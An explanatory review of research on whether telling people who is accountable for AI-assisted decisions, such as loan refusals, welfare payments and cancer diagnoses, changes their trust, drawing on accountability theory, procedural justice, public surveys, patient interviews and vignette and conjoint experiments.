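# Does disclosing who is accountable for AI decisions change public trust?

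## What can be disclosed, and how trust is measured

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Disclosure means giving the people affected some explanation of how a decision was made and who is accountable for it. Lawmakers and researchers commonly expect disclosure to raise public trust. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, for instance, argue in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in AI grows with legal certainty about who is accountable for it. Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have tested this claim with surveys, experiments and records of people's behavior.

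Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after a machine-learning system scores her application and a loan officer looks at the score. The refusal letter could name the accountable party, meaning the person or body that must explain the decision, answer questions about it and face consequences if it was wrong. It could describe an appeal route, a way for her to have the decision reviewed. It could also carry an AI label, a statement that AI made the decision or helped to make it. Some laws already require one or more of these disclosures. Often the bank will also mention a human in the loop, a person who reviews the AI output and can change it before it takes effect, but only the appeal route gives the applicant something to do.

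### What "accountable" means, and why AI blurs it

Many writers on AI use the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, professional tribunal or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens says "consequences" and not "sanctions" because some forums, like ombudsmen, often have no power to punish but can still secure redress. It is enough that consequences are possible, even if no one imposes them.

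This definition is stricter than everyday usage. Transparency does not meet it, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body having to scrutinise it. A letter that only names the head of lending is therefore a piece of transparency. It points to accountability if somebody can question the head of lending and that questioning can have consequences. In an example from Novelli and colleagues, a bank whose creditworthiness algorithm used discriminatory data answers to a customer who requests an explanation, and may revise its decision as a result. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separated this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy readiness to answer for oneself. "We take responsibility for our decisions" claims the virtue, while an ombudsman's address is part of the mechanism, so an experiment that tests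 one wording may reveal little about the effect of the other.

Disclosure also requires deciding whom to name. This is difficult because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to policies and decisions that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Machine learning involves even more people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows a model through its stages, with loan decisions as one example. One group turns lending into a prediction task and picks the data. Another chooses a type of model, perhaps one that a different company designed. Developers train many versions and keep the one that does best on a measure they chose, and another group monitors the model once it is in use. A bias could enter at the first stage and grow at a later one.

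Knowledge is spread along the same chain. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that the developer knows the model's weak points but not how a bank will use it. The firm that adapts the model for lending is often smaller and has less technical ability. The bank understands its own lending but may never learn of the weak points, because firms keep such knowledge confidential for commercial reasons. Some risks also appear only when two firms' components are combined. The loan officer, who comes last, is supposed to exercise judgement but may in practice accept the score without scrutiny. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same division of knowledge in hiring, among data vendors, model developers, platforms and employers. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026),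 each actor tends to answer only for the component it directly controls.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility in such cases, and each would lead to a different letter. If the forum treats the organisation as a single actor, the bank names itself. If it follows the chain of command, the bank names its head of lending, who takes the blame publicly and deals with subordinates internally. If it holds every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suitable only in special cases such as small collegiate bodies, the bank could name any employee. If it apportions blame by actual contribution, as medical tribunals do, the right name might be that of the loan officer or an engineer at another company. Reed and colleagues would hold the bank mainly responsible but also give duties to the firms further up the supply chain.

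Clearly naming who is accountable still leaves open what they are accountable for. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that who is to blame for a harm and who must pay compensation are separate questions. "The bank is responsible for this decision" could be a promise to pay, an admission of possible fault, or neither.

An AI label can work against naming an accountable party. Cooper and colleagues revisit the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that once people blame a computer, they tend to underestimate the part humans played. When a bank writes "an automated system assessed your application", the applicant cannot easily tell whether it is informing her or making an excuse.

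The case for disclosure need not depend on trust. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, calls the lack of any way to appeal against adverse algorithmic decisions a glaring source of injustice, and it would remain one even if appeal routes did not increase anyone's confidence in banks.

### Trust and its neighbours

Trust is a willingness to rely on a decision-maker despite the risk of being let down. Trustworthiness is whether the decision-maker deserves that reliance. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, emphasizes this distinction. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot build trust into it, because trust is an inference people make, often quickly and from little evidence. People can distrust a bank with a sound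 scoring model and trust one with a biased model. The sensible aim is warranted trust, which rises and falls with how well the system and its safeguards work.

In the model that Everett and colleagues adapt, actual trustworthiness influences perceived trustworthiness, which influences the attitude of trust, which influences behaviour. Each only loosely determines the next, and researchers measure different parts of the chain. Some ask, "Do you trust ChatGPT?" Many use multi-question scales that mix willingness to rely on a system with opinions about its abilities. Others watch whether people follow a system's advice, delegate a task to it or change their own judgement after hearing from it. Attitude and behaviour do not always match. Some people report that they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study that the review cites, participants reported less trust in AI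 moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either.

Researchers in law and politics often ask instead about perceived fairness, the sense that the process or the result was just, and perceived legitimacy, the belief that the decision-maker decided properly and that people should accept the result. They often measure legitimacy by combining questions on acceptance, fairness and trust. The refused applicant could think the procedure was fair, the refusal wrong and the bank untrustworthy, and averaging her three answers would hide these differences.

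Stated preference covers what people say they want or would do when nothing depends on the answer. Observed behaviour covers what they do when the choice is real, such as refusing, consenting, appealing or paying. Behaviour is better evidence of what matters to people, but it can be ambiguous. An applicant who appeals a refusal may distrust the decision, or she may trust the people who hear appeals. If she does nothing, she may have accepted the refusal, or she may not believe anyone would listen.

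### Two opposed predictions

The hopeful prediction comes from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, apart from the decision itself. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker asked American students to judge imaginary methods of settling disputes, and found that they cared about being able to put their case even when someone else would decide it. Tom Tyler, the psychologist who did most to extend this work, sets out four principles in the journal of the American Judges Association: voice (a chance to tell one's side before the decision), neutrality, respect, and trust in the motives of the person deciding. Tyler says people accept a loss more willingly after a fair procedure.

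Tyler's main illustration is a study, published in a 2002 book, of 1,656 people in Los Angeles and Oakland who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, 239 of them with a court. For court decisions, the study estimated how many standard deviations people's willingness to accept the decision changed when one factor rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. These standardised coefficients were 0.68 for the fairness of the procedure, 0.20 for the fairness of the outcome and −0.11 for how favourable the outcome was.

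Real choices sometimes bear this out. MacCoun's (2005) review of three decades of such research, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes a New Jersey scheme that sent small car-accident claims to quick, informal arbitration to relieve the courts. Cases took longer, because litigants who would have settled privately now wanted a hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, and the most common reason litigants gave was to tell their side of the story. Other findings support the theory less strongly. In the same Californian research, perceived trustworthiness and fair treatment predicted acceptance with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32, but these fell to 0.12 and 0.06 for a direct measure of compliance. These are also correlations, and people may remember a procedure as fair because they accept the decision.

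Procedural justice research suggests that an appeal route gives a refused loan applicant a voice and a named accountable party shows respect, so the applicant should accept the refusal more readily. Legal scholars have begun to apply this idea to machines. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested it on AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, and Martin and Waldman tested it on algorithmic decisions by firms in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*

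The more pessimistic prediction is that an honest disclosure can lower trust in a bank that is no worse than a competitor that discloses nothing. People usually know little about the systems they are judging, so they rely on cues, which are surface features from which they infer whether something deserves trust. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, modelled how AI systems convey cues and how people process them, partly out of concern that sellers would use cues to win trust they had not earned. They were interested in communicating trustworthiness, but a cue can also signal risk, or judgement handed over to a machine. An AI label may suggest that nobody at the bank looked at the file, an appeal route may suggest that the bank expects to be wrong fairly often, and a named accountable party may suggest that somebody foresaw trouble.

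The two accounts overlap, since in both the applicant looks to the procedure for information about the bank. MacCoun describes a theory by Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos in which people who cannot tell whether an outcome is right or an authority trustworthy rely on the fairness of the procedure instead, and voice matters less to them once they know. If so, disclosure should have the most effect when the decision-maker is a stranger. The accounts disagree about what a disclosure means to the person who receives it. An appeal route gives the applicant voice if she uses it, but if she only reads about it, it may be no more than a cue, which could raise or lower her trust.

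A rise in acceptance also would not prove that the bank had earned it. MacCoun recounts a settlement conference where the lawyers had already agreed on terms, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After telling her story there, she agreed to the settlement.

### How the experiments work, and how to read their numbers

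In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a case, then ask them to rate it. For example, half of 1,000 participants might read a bank's refusal letter that includes an appeal route, while the other half read the same letter without one. All of them then rate their trust in the bank from 1 to 7. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference between them beyond ordinary sampling error must come from the appeal route.

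Researchers often report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Averages of 4.3 and 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 give d = 0.2, which by convention is small. The effect is easier to picture as the chance that a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group. If ratings follow a bell curve, the difference between two such people has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, in units of the original standard deviation, so the chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For d = 0.2 the chance is about 56%, compared with 50% if the appeal route had no effect. It is 64% for d = 0.5 and 71% for d = 0.8.

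A statistically significant effect can still be small. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.12, so an effect of 0.2 is significant. With 5,000 in each group, an effect of 0.05 would also be significant, even though a randomly chosen person from the group with higher average trust would report more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group only 51% of the time.

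In a conjoint experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two options shown side by side, with every feature set at random. The options might be two lenders that differ in accuracy, speed, use of AI, appeal route and accountable party. The usual result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one feature changes the chance that people choose an option, averaged over all the other features. An AMCE of 0.10 for an appeal route means that having one raises a lender's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. If half of all the lenders shown have an appeal route, people choose lenders with one 55% of the time and lenders without one 45% of the time. These rates include pairs that match on that feature, where the choice can't show a preference for it. When only one lender offers an appeal, people choose that lender 60% of the time.

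If participants choose options with an appeal route 60% of the time, everybody may lean slightly towards having one, or a fifth of participants may always insist on it while the rest do not care. The figure therefore does not show that 60% of people want an appeal route. An AMCE also depends on the other features in the experiment. Adding one that matters much more to participants, such as a much lower interest rate, usually shrinks the AMCE for the appeal route, even though nobody has changed their mind about appeals.

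Both designs are good at establishing cause, but they differ from real decisions. Participants have nothing at stake, and they read the disclosure because researchers show it to them, whereas a real applicant may stop reading at the refusal. MacCoun reports a study in which people asked before a decision preferred whichever procedure promised them the best result, but afterwards judged it by how well it had treated them. Someone reading about an invented refusal is in neither position. MacCoun also gives the best defence of such artificial studies, which is that a reason to doubt a finding applies elsewhere is not proof that it doesn't. An analysis of 190 procedural justice studies seemed to show that laboratory and field results disagreed, but the discrepancy turned out to be a statistical error. That evidence, though, comes largely from courts and workplaces where people dealt with other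 people rather than AI.

Vignettes are also limited because participants can take the appeal route as given, whereas a real applicant has to judge whether anyone will respond to an appeal. And a higher average trust rating is desirable only if the bank deserves it. To measure warranted trust, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the scoring system as well as the wording of the letter, and test whether people trusted the better systems more.

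## Opinion surveys and interviews: what people say they want

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of what the public thinks of AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments. They also found that researchers often use "trust", "acceptance", "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably, so a survey percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the question asked.

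### Accountability, appeals and notice

The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), questioned 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, through online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. Each person considered one randomly assigned kind of AI (generative, healthcare, human resources, or AI in general) and rated eight endings to the sentence "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…". Overall, 82% at least somewhat agreed with "it is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong with the system", and 84% with "it allows for human intervention to correct, override, or challenge recommendations and output". Agreement ranged from 74% for assurance by an independent third party to 86% for a right to opt out of having one's data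 used.

For Britain, the fullest evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey with the Alan Turing Institute of 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. The researchers invited a random sample from a standing panel, and 62% took part. The survey asked about comfort, which is a looser idea than trust. Respondents could choose several answers when asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. The most common answer was laws and regulations, chosen by 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing against AI decisions were chosen by 65%, and information on how an AI system had reached a decision about them by 61%.

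People also want a forum in Bovens's sense. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* covers UK polling from December 2025 in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. According to NatCen, the National Centre for Social Research, around seven in ten people would feel more comfortable if laws and regulations governed AI, on the left and the right alike.

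### Cancer scans, loans and benefits

General questions about "AI" hide large differences between its uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked separately about eight of them. These are the three most common concerns for the uses closest to medicine, credit and government:

| Concern | Cancer risk from a scan | Loan repayment risk | Welfare eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on technology | 64% | 57% | 60% |
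| Accounting for individual differences | not in top three | 59% | 60% |
| Accountability for mistakes | 50% | not in top three | not in top three |
| Transparency in decision-making | 41% | 54% | 54% |

Accountability for mistakes is among people's top three concerns only when AI is used for cancer. With loans and benefits, people worry more that the system will miss what is particular to their case. Naming the head of lending does little to address that worry, whereas an appeal route at least lets applicants explain their circumstances. So the disclosure people would value most may differ between a hospital and a bank.

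Only 24% of respondents had heard of lenders using AI to judge loan repayment, and 18% had heard of its use in welfare, so most of the answers about those two uses came from people who had just learned from the questionnaire that such systems exist.

Answers also depend on what people are rating. In the same survey, 86% thought AI was beneficial for assessing cancer risk and 47% thought so for welfare. But when the polling firm Opinium asked more than 2,000 UK adults about AI in public services, only 38% were comfortable with it in the National Health Service, the highest figure for any service. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports these results from work by the charity Nesta. Just 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. People can see the benefit of a cancer-detecting tool and still doubt the organisation that will run it.

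Kirchberger (2026) surveyed 524 US adults in November 2025 for *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asking which arrangement they would trust most if they needed "a complex diagnosis". Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, and 26.7% chose a doctor who decides first and then uses AI to confirm. Only 7.8% chose the usual form of human in the loop, in which AI decides first and a doctor reviews the decision.

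The other 92% do not necessarily distrust it, because the question asked only for a favourite. People could answer that they had no preference or did not know, and 2.7% did. But the answers do not distinguish somebody who trusted the doctor alone slightly more from somebody who did not trust AI at all. The question also gave no information on how accurate each arrangement would be, and it left "complex diagnosis" undefined, as Kirchberger acknowledges. The sample was a convenience panel in which 65% were men and 4% were under 30. Another item asked how their doctor had reacted in "that consultation when you discussed AI information", as if everyone had had one, and 91% picked a reaction. Either this was an unusual group of patients or some of them described a conversation that never happened, which raises doubts about how carefully people answered.

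### Who answers

In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients electronically between November 2024 and January 2025. The patients all came from one San Francisco safety-net health system, which serves vulnerable people, so they may not represent the wider public. Of the 313 who completed the survey, 92% wanted notice when clinicians used AI in their care, and 82% wanted clinicians to oversee it. About 64% said they would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors.

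Only 5% of those invited replied, and 92% of them wanted notice. Leaving weighting aside, that is 4.6% of everyone invited. Because the views of the other 95% are unknown, the true share could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%. The same worst-case calculation for the Ada Lovelace Institute's 65% on appeals, with its 62% response rate, gives a range of 40% to 78%. The extremes of both ranges are unlikely, but the second range rules out far more possibilities.

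Phelps and colleagues weighted the replies to resemble the hospital's patients, but this only partly corrected the imbalance. White patients were 22% of the population, 49% of respondents and 40% after weighting. Hispanic patients were 42% of the population, 23% of respondents and 30% after weighting. This kind of weighting also cannot correct for people who answered because AI interests them, which matters because respondents who knew more about AI saw its benefits as larger relative to its risks.

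### Somebody to hold responsible

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but let them explain why they want a human involved. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports interviews held in 2024 with 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79 whose diagnosis had involved an AI tool that analyses MRI scans. The men wanted a doctor to make the final decision and be accountable for it. One said that if a machine made the mistake, there would be nobody to blame.

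These men wanted a doctor involved even though they expected AI to read the scans better. One reasoned that a system that had assessed a million cases had to be better than a doctor with only his own knowledge, but he still thought the responsibility belonged to the doctor. Another said that if a doctor overrode an AI warning and missed a growing cancer, it would damage his trust in the health system. These patients expected an accountable doctor to use the tool sensibly, which includes taking its warnings seriously.

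Belgian patients said similar things. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer in Liège during 2025, then held interviews and focus groups with 16 of them. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The researchers also interviewed 11 doctors, some of whom were uneasy about this arrangement because they would be liable for a system they could neither modify nor audit. The patients' demand for one answerable person is hard to meet when many people contribute to a decision, which is known as the problem of many hands.

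It is less clear whether that person must be the treating doctor. Berger and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients assigned the most responsibility for an AI misdiagnosis to the hospital, followed by the radiologist and then the developers. Men who have just described a good relationship with their urologist may naturally name the urologist as the person responsible.

Those relationships limit how far the findings generalize. In Liège, 86% of the men surveyed agreed that health institutions provide the best quality of care. The Norwegians had all consented to AI in their diagnosis, and one explained that trust in the technology "comes down to trust in the person". An accountable doctor seems to help these patients trust AI by extending trust they already have. Lind and van den Bos's theory instead predicts that safeguards matter most when people deal with strangers. A refused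 loan applicant who has never met the loan officer would gain little from the officer's accountability if it depends on existing trust, but a good deal if Lind and van den Bos are right. Interviews with trusting patients cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Why the percentages probably run high

Suppose a bank read that 82% of people would be more willing to trust AI if they knew who was accountable, and so added the name of the person accountable to its refusal letters. It should expect a much smaller effect on trust than the figure suggests.

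One reason is that these questions present safeguards without any drawbacks. A refused mortgage applicant may like the idea of human review, but like it less if it takes three weeks and the house seller wants an answer in one. Some safeguards may not be available at all. Jackson (2026), in *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, points out that hospitals may build AI into back-office functions that they cannot switch off for one patient, so a general right to opt out would be hard to honour.

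A few surveys mention a trade-off, and support for safeguards holds up fairly well. The Ada Lovelace Institute told people that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than a human, but that their decisions cannot always be explained. Only 8% then said accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% wanted an explanation with every decision, including 37% who thought humans should make the decisions anyway. In a King's College London survey covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. But these trade-offs are vague, and respondents did not have to say, for example, how many missed cancers they would accept in exchange for an explanation. Conjoint experiments, including one on medical AI, come closer to a real choice because respondents must weigh safeguards against other features.

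People also find it hard to reject a safeguard. Seven of the eight that Gillespie and colleagues listed drew between 82% and 86% agreement, although they included measures as different as staff training, international standards and a human override. Such similar answers suggest a general approval of precautions. They may also reflect worry. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, average agreement rose from 72% to 80%, while trust in AI fell in most of them.

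The answer "more willing" also doesn't show how large the change is. If 82% of people each gained 0.2 points of trust on a seven-point scale and the rest gained nothing, all 82% would have answered truthfully, but the average would rise by only 0.16 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a Cohen's d of 0.11, about half of what researchers call a small effect.

Finally, people who say a measure "would make me more comfortable" are predicting their own reaction, and they have little practice at this kind of prediction. In Liège, 70.6% of patients agreed that AI could improve prostate cancer diagnosis, but only 45.1% said they would want such tools used in their own diagnosis. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, and neither required patients to act. Records of real refusals and appeals are a better test of such predictions. People also need to know about a safeguard before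 it can reassure them. While 84% of respondents told Gillespie and colleagues that laws or policies on responsible use would raise their trust, 83% knew of none that applied to AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the European Union had already adopted its AI Act.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that people who thought current regulation adequate trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.67). In their statistical model, institutional factors predicted trust more strongly than expected benefits, perceived risks or knowledge of AI. But people who view AI favourably will tend to give positive answers to both sets of questions, and the researchers warn against inferring causation from the figures. Their institutional factor also combines the adequacy of laws with confidence in governments, companies and universities, so it cannot isolate the effect of naming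 who is accountable.

### What people think they are owed

The surveys do measure what people expect from those who make decisions about them. Jackson takes this view of a synthesis by Hou and colleagues, which covers 25 interview-based and other qualitative studies in which patients from several countries feared a loss of accountability in health organisations. Hou and colleagues consider these fears well founded and want policy to address them, rather than treating them as misconceptions to correct. They recommend that patients be able to request a human review of AI decisions. Jackson adds that providers, health systems and AI vendors should settle who is responsible for what before clinical use begins.

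If the answers are read as claims about what people are owed, most of the objections do not undermine them. People can believe they are owed an appeal without ever intending to use it, and their claim still holds if they would not pay for it, though someone has to. This reading also helps explain why 92% of respondents in San Francisco wanted to be told about the use of AI. A patient may want to know so that she can ask questions or refuse. Her trust may fall when she finds out, but that would not weaken her claim to be told.

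The British survey question was about comfort and the global one was about trust, so any sense of entitlement has to be inferred from the answers. The Norwegian interviews provide more direct evidence. Men who expected the machine to read their scans better than a doctor still wanted a doctor to be accountable for the result. This preference is hard to explain as a prediction about accuracy and seems much more like a view about who ought to be responsible for a diagnosis.

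## Experiments on naming who is accountable

Surveys and interviews show that people want someone to be accountable for AI-assisted decisions. Few researchers have tested experimentally how much trust depends on who is accountable, and nearly all of them have named a role, such as "the doctor" or "the officials who run the system", rather than a specific person the applicant could contact.

### A welfare payment in China

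The most direct test is *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 978 people in China to imagine that they were about to receive a welfare payment but did not yet know the amount. The city's social security bureau used an AI system, built by an outside company, to calculate the payment once the applicant typed in a name, and staff then confirmed the figure. Participants also read that either the AI system itself, its developers or the officials operating it would be accountable for the system to a group of political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens. Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated each from 1 to 7 for trust, fairness and acceptance.

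Results for trust, acceptance and perceived fairness were similar, except that naming the developers instead of the AI system raised trust and acceptance without reliably raising perceived fairness. The table shows the main results for trust. Its last column is the difference divided by the published Cohen's d, which should equal the standard deviation of individual answers.

| Comparison | Difference in trust (points) | Published d | Implied spread |
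|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over the AI system, as accountable party | 0.099 | 0.028 | 3.5 |
| Officials over developers, as accountable party | 0.298 | 0.146 | 2.0 |
| Citizens over political leaders, as forum | 0.117 | 0.087 | 1.3 |
| Citizens over experts, as forum | 0.183 | 0.134 | 1.4 |

The implied standard deviations should be similar because all four rows use the same ratings, but they differ. The value of 3.5 is impossible, since the standard deviation would be only about 3 even if half the participants had answered 1 and the other half 7. Some of the mismatch could arise if the researchers calculated d from raw averages, because the differences come from a model that accounts for each person giving three ratings. Alternatively, 0.298 may be the gap between officials and the AI system. The gap between officials and developers would then be about 0.199, and dividing that by 0.146 gives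 a standard deviation of 1.36, in line with the two forum rows. The differences in points are therefore safer to use than the d values, though 0.298 is itself uncertain.

The effects are small. With a standard deviation of 1.36 and a gap of 0.3 points, a reader of the better-liked version has about a 56% chance of reporting more trust than a reader of the other. A reader of the version naming citizens has about a 52% chance of reporting more trust than a reader of the version naming political leaders.

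Officials probably did best because they are the people an applicant would deal with, which is how Wang and colleagues explain it. Koshmanova and colleagues similarly suggest that Belgian cancer patients wanted a physician behind every decision because the clinician is the most immediate person who can answer for it. Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer experts to ordinary citizens as the forum, since experts can follow how such a system works, but experts did no better than political leaders. The researchers suggest that the Chinese public sees experts as close to the government and has trusted them less since the Covid-19 pandemic, but they thought of this after seeing the result and did not test it. They also doubt that citizens could do the job in practice, because citizens have few channels for questioning an agency.

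Every version named an accountable party and a forum, so the experiment shows whom it is better to name but not whether naming someone is better than naming no one, which an agency would need to know when deciding whether to add such a line to its letters. Staff also confirmed the payment in every version, so even participants who read that the AI system was accountable knew that a person had looked at the result. That may have kept the differences small.

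Wang and colleagues recruited 1,672 participants and excluded 694 of them, 116 for answering too fast and 578 for failing an attention check that asked who was accountable, and to whom, in the case they had just read. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the effect on people who take the information in, but a real notice also goes to people who don't, and about a third of these paid readers failed the check. If the disclosure had no effect on anyone excluded, the average difference of 0.298 would shrink to about 0.17. The check also came after participants had read their randomly assigned version, so if one version was easier to remember than another, the people left in each group may have differed in more than what they read.

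Wang and colleagues see their effects as a lower bound because public demands for accountability usually grow after a failure, and in their story the payment is on its way and the applicant has no complaint. That is plausible, but other parts of the design push the estimates up. Participants read three versions that differed only in who was accountable to whom, which would have drawn their attention to that difference. They were also young (about 30 on average), said they understood the basics of AI, and reported high trust in both AI and the government.

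### When the decision costs the citizen something

*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments, with 1,135 participants in China, on how accountability and effectiveness affect the perceived legitimacy of AI decisions by public bodies. Accountability mattered most when the decision brought the citizen a loss, while effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good for the citizen. How the two factors combined also depended on the outcome.

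This would make sense if people look for an accountable party mainly when they have something to ask. Someone who is paid in full has little reason to wonder who would explain the decision, but a refused loan applicant does have a reason to. Experiments with neutral or favorable outcomes therefore probably understate how much disclosure would help refused applicants. A bank that wants to know whether its refusal letters work should study refusals separately from approvals.

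The result is less reassuring if the question is whether trust is warranted. Accountability increases perceived legitimacy most among people who lost out, some of whom will have lost out because the system was wrong. If a statement about accountability makes them more willing to accept the decision, it may also make them less likely to challenge it. Whether that is good depends on how the accountable party handles complaints, which participants in a survey experiment cannot find out.

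Losses also differ from mistakes, since a correct refusal is a loss and an overpayment is a mistake that the citizen may welcome. People may therefore assign blame differently after mistakes than after losses. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for errors that involved AI than for purely human ones.

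All the evidence so far comes from China. Wang and colleagues expect that people in other countries might prefer experts or elected politicians as the forum, depending on how those countries are governed. Their finding on front-line officials seems more likely to hold elsewhere, since it matches what Belgian patients said about doctors.

### Choosing who is responsible for a diagnosis

Accountability plays a much larger role in conjoint experiments on medical AI. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, 61% of those invited from a consumer panel. In each of twelve choices, respondents saw three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, and picked the best or "none of these". The systems varied in six features, which the researchers drew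 from focus groups and earlier literature.

The researchers reported each feature's share of the total weight instead of AMCEs. For each of the six features, they estimated the gap in attractiveness between its best and worst versions, then expressed that gap as a percentage of the sum of all six gaps. Whether the physician or the AI system was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight, explainability for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%. In the same units, moving responsibility from the AI system to the physician counted about six and a half times as much as improving the system from "equally good" as a physician to "significantly better".

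In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 596 people in Singapore between August and October 2023. Responsibility again received the most weight, but at 31.5% it was only slightly ahead of explainability (27.7%). Testing for discrimination followed at 15.9%. Respondents with a bachelor's degree gave responsibility slightly more weight than those without one (33.1% against 29.6%).

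These percentages depend heavily on the options respondents were given. Neither survey included an AI system that was worse than a doctor. Ploug and colleagues left out such a system because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt one, but they acknowledge that including it would probably have given performance more weight. Respondents were therefore deciding how much extra accuracy to give up for an accountable doctor when the AI was already at least as good as a doctor, so the results don't show whether they would accept a bad system because a doctor would answer for it.

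It is also unclear what respondents understood by "the AI system is responsible". Software can hardly answer a forum's questions or face consequences, so many people may have read the phrase as meaning that nobody would be responsible. If so, these surveys come closer than Wang and colleagues did to comparing an accountable party with none, which would help explain why the preference looks so strong. The setting may also contribute, since being in hospital is more frightening than waiting for a welfare payment. And a conjoint experiment makes people choose between systems, so even a mild preference can decide a choice if the other features matter little.

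The two surveys also worded the question differently. The Danish survey asked about responsibility for the final decision, which could mean either making the decision or answering for it, so a respondent who chose the physician may only have wanted a human involved. The Singapore survey asked who ultimately bears responsibility for the AI system's suggestions, which is closer to accountability. This difference in wording may be why the weight fell by a third. But the surveys were also run in different countries, one before and one after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the drop.

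### What people infer from a human decision-maker

Giving a person's name or role might raise trust because readers think a human is more competent, kinder or more honest than a machine. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measured these impressions separately for a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed to detect illegal holiday rentals. The researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out their own property to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment with 223 English speakers in the Global North, recruited through the online panel Prolific.

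About half of the participants read that the AI system assessed a reported address and that a warning letter went out based on its output. The others read that the AI system only screened addresses, and that a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the warning. The researchers call this difference the decision-maker's "profile". Because the two versions differ in who decides, and the civil servant was not named, the experiment is mainly about human involvement and only indirectly about accountability.

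Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity from −3 to +3, and then rated the fairness of the process. Adding the civil servant improved all three impressions, explaining about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% in integrity and 18% in benevolence. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 (Cohen's d of roughly 0.9), a far larger effect than any in the Chinese welfare experiment, where a person confirmed the result in every version. Participants still rated the city that sent the warning letters as slightly unkind on average, even when a civil servant sent them.

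Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also gave higher ratings for fairness, by 0.42 points for each extra point of ability and 0.63 for each extra point of integrity. Perceived benevolence added nothing after controlling for the other two. Yurrita and colleagues then estimated how much of the civil servant's 1.25-point effect on fairness passed through each impression. In separate calculations, they found that all of it passed through ability (1.40) and all of it through integrity (1.23). The two estimates add up to more than twice the total effect, so they must largely overlap. Participants who liked the arrangement may simply have given it good marks on every question. The experiment randomised the civil servant but not participants' impressions, so it cannot show that perceived competence or honesty produced the fairness ratings.

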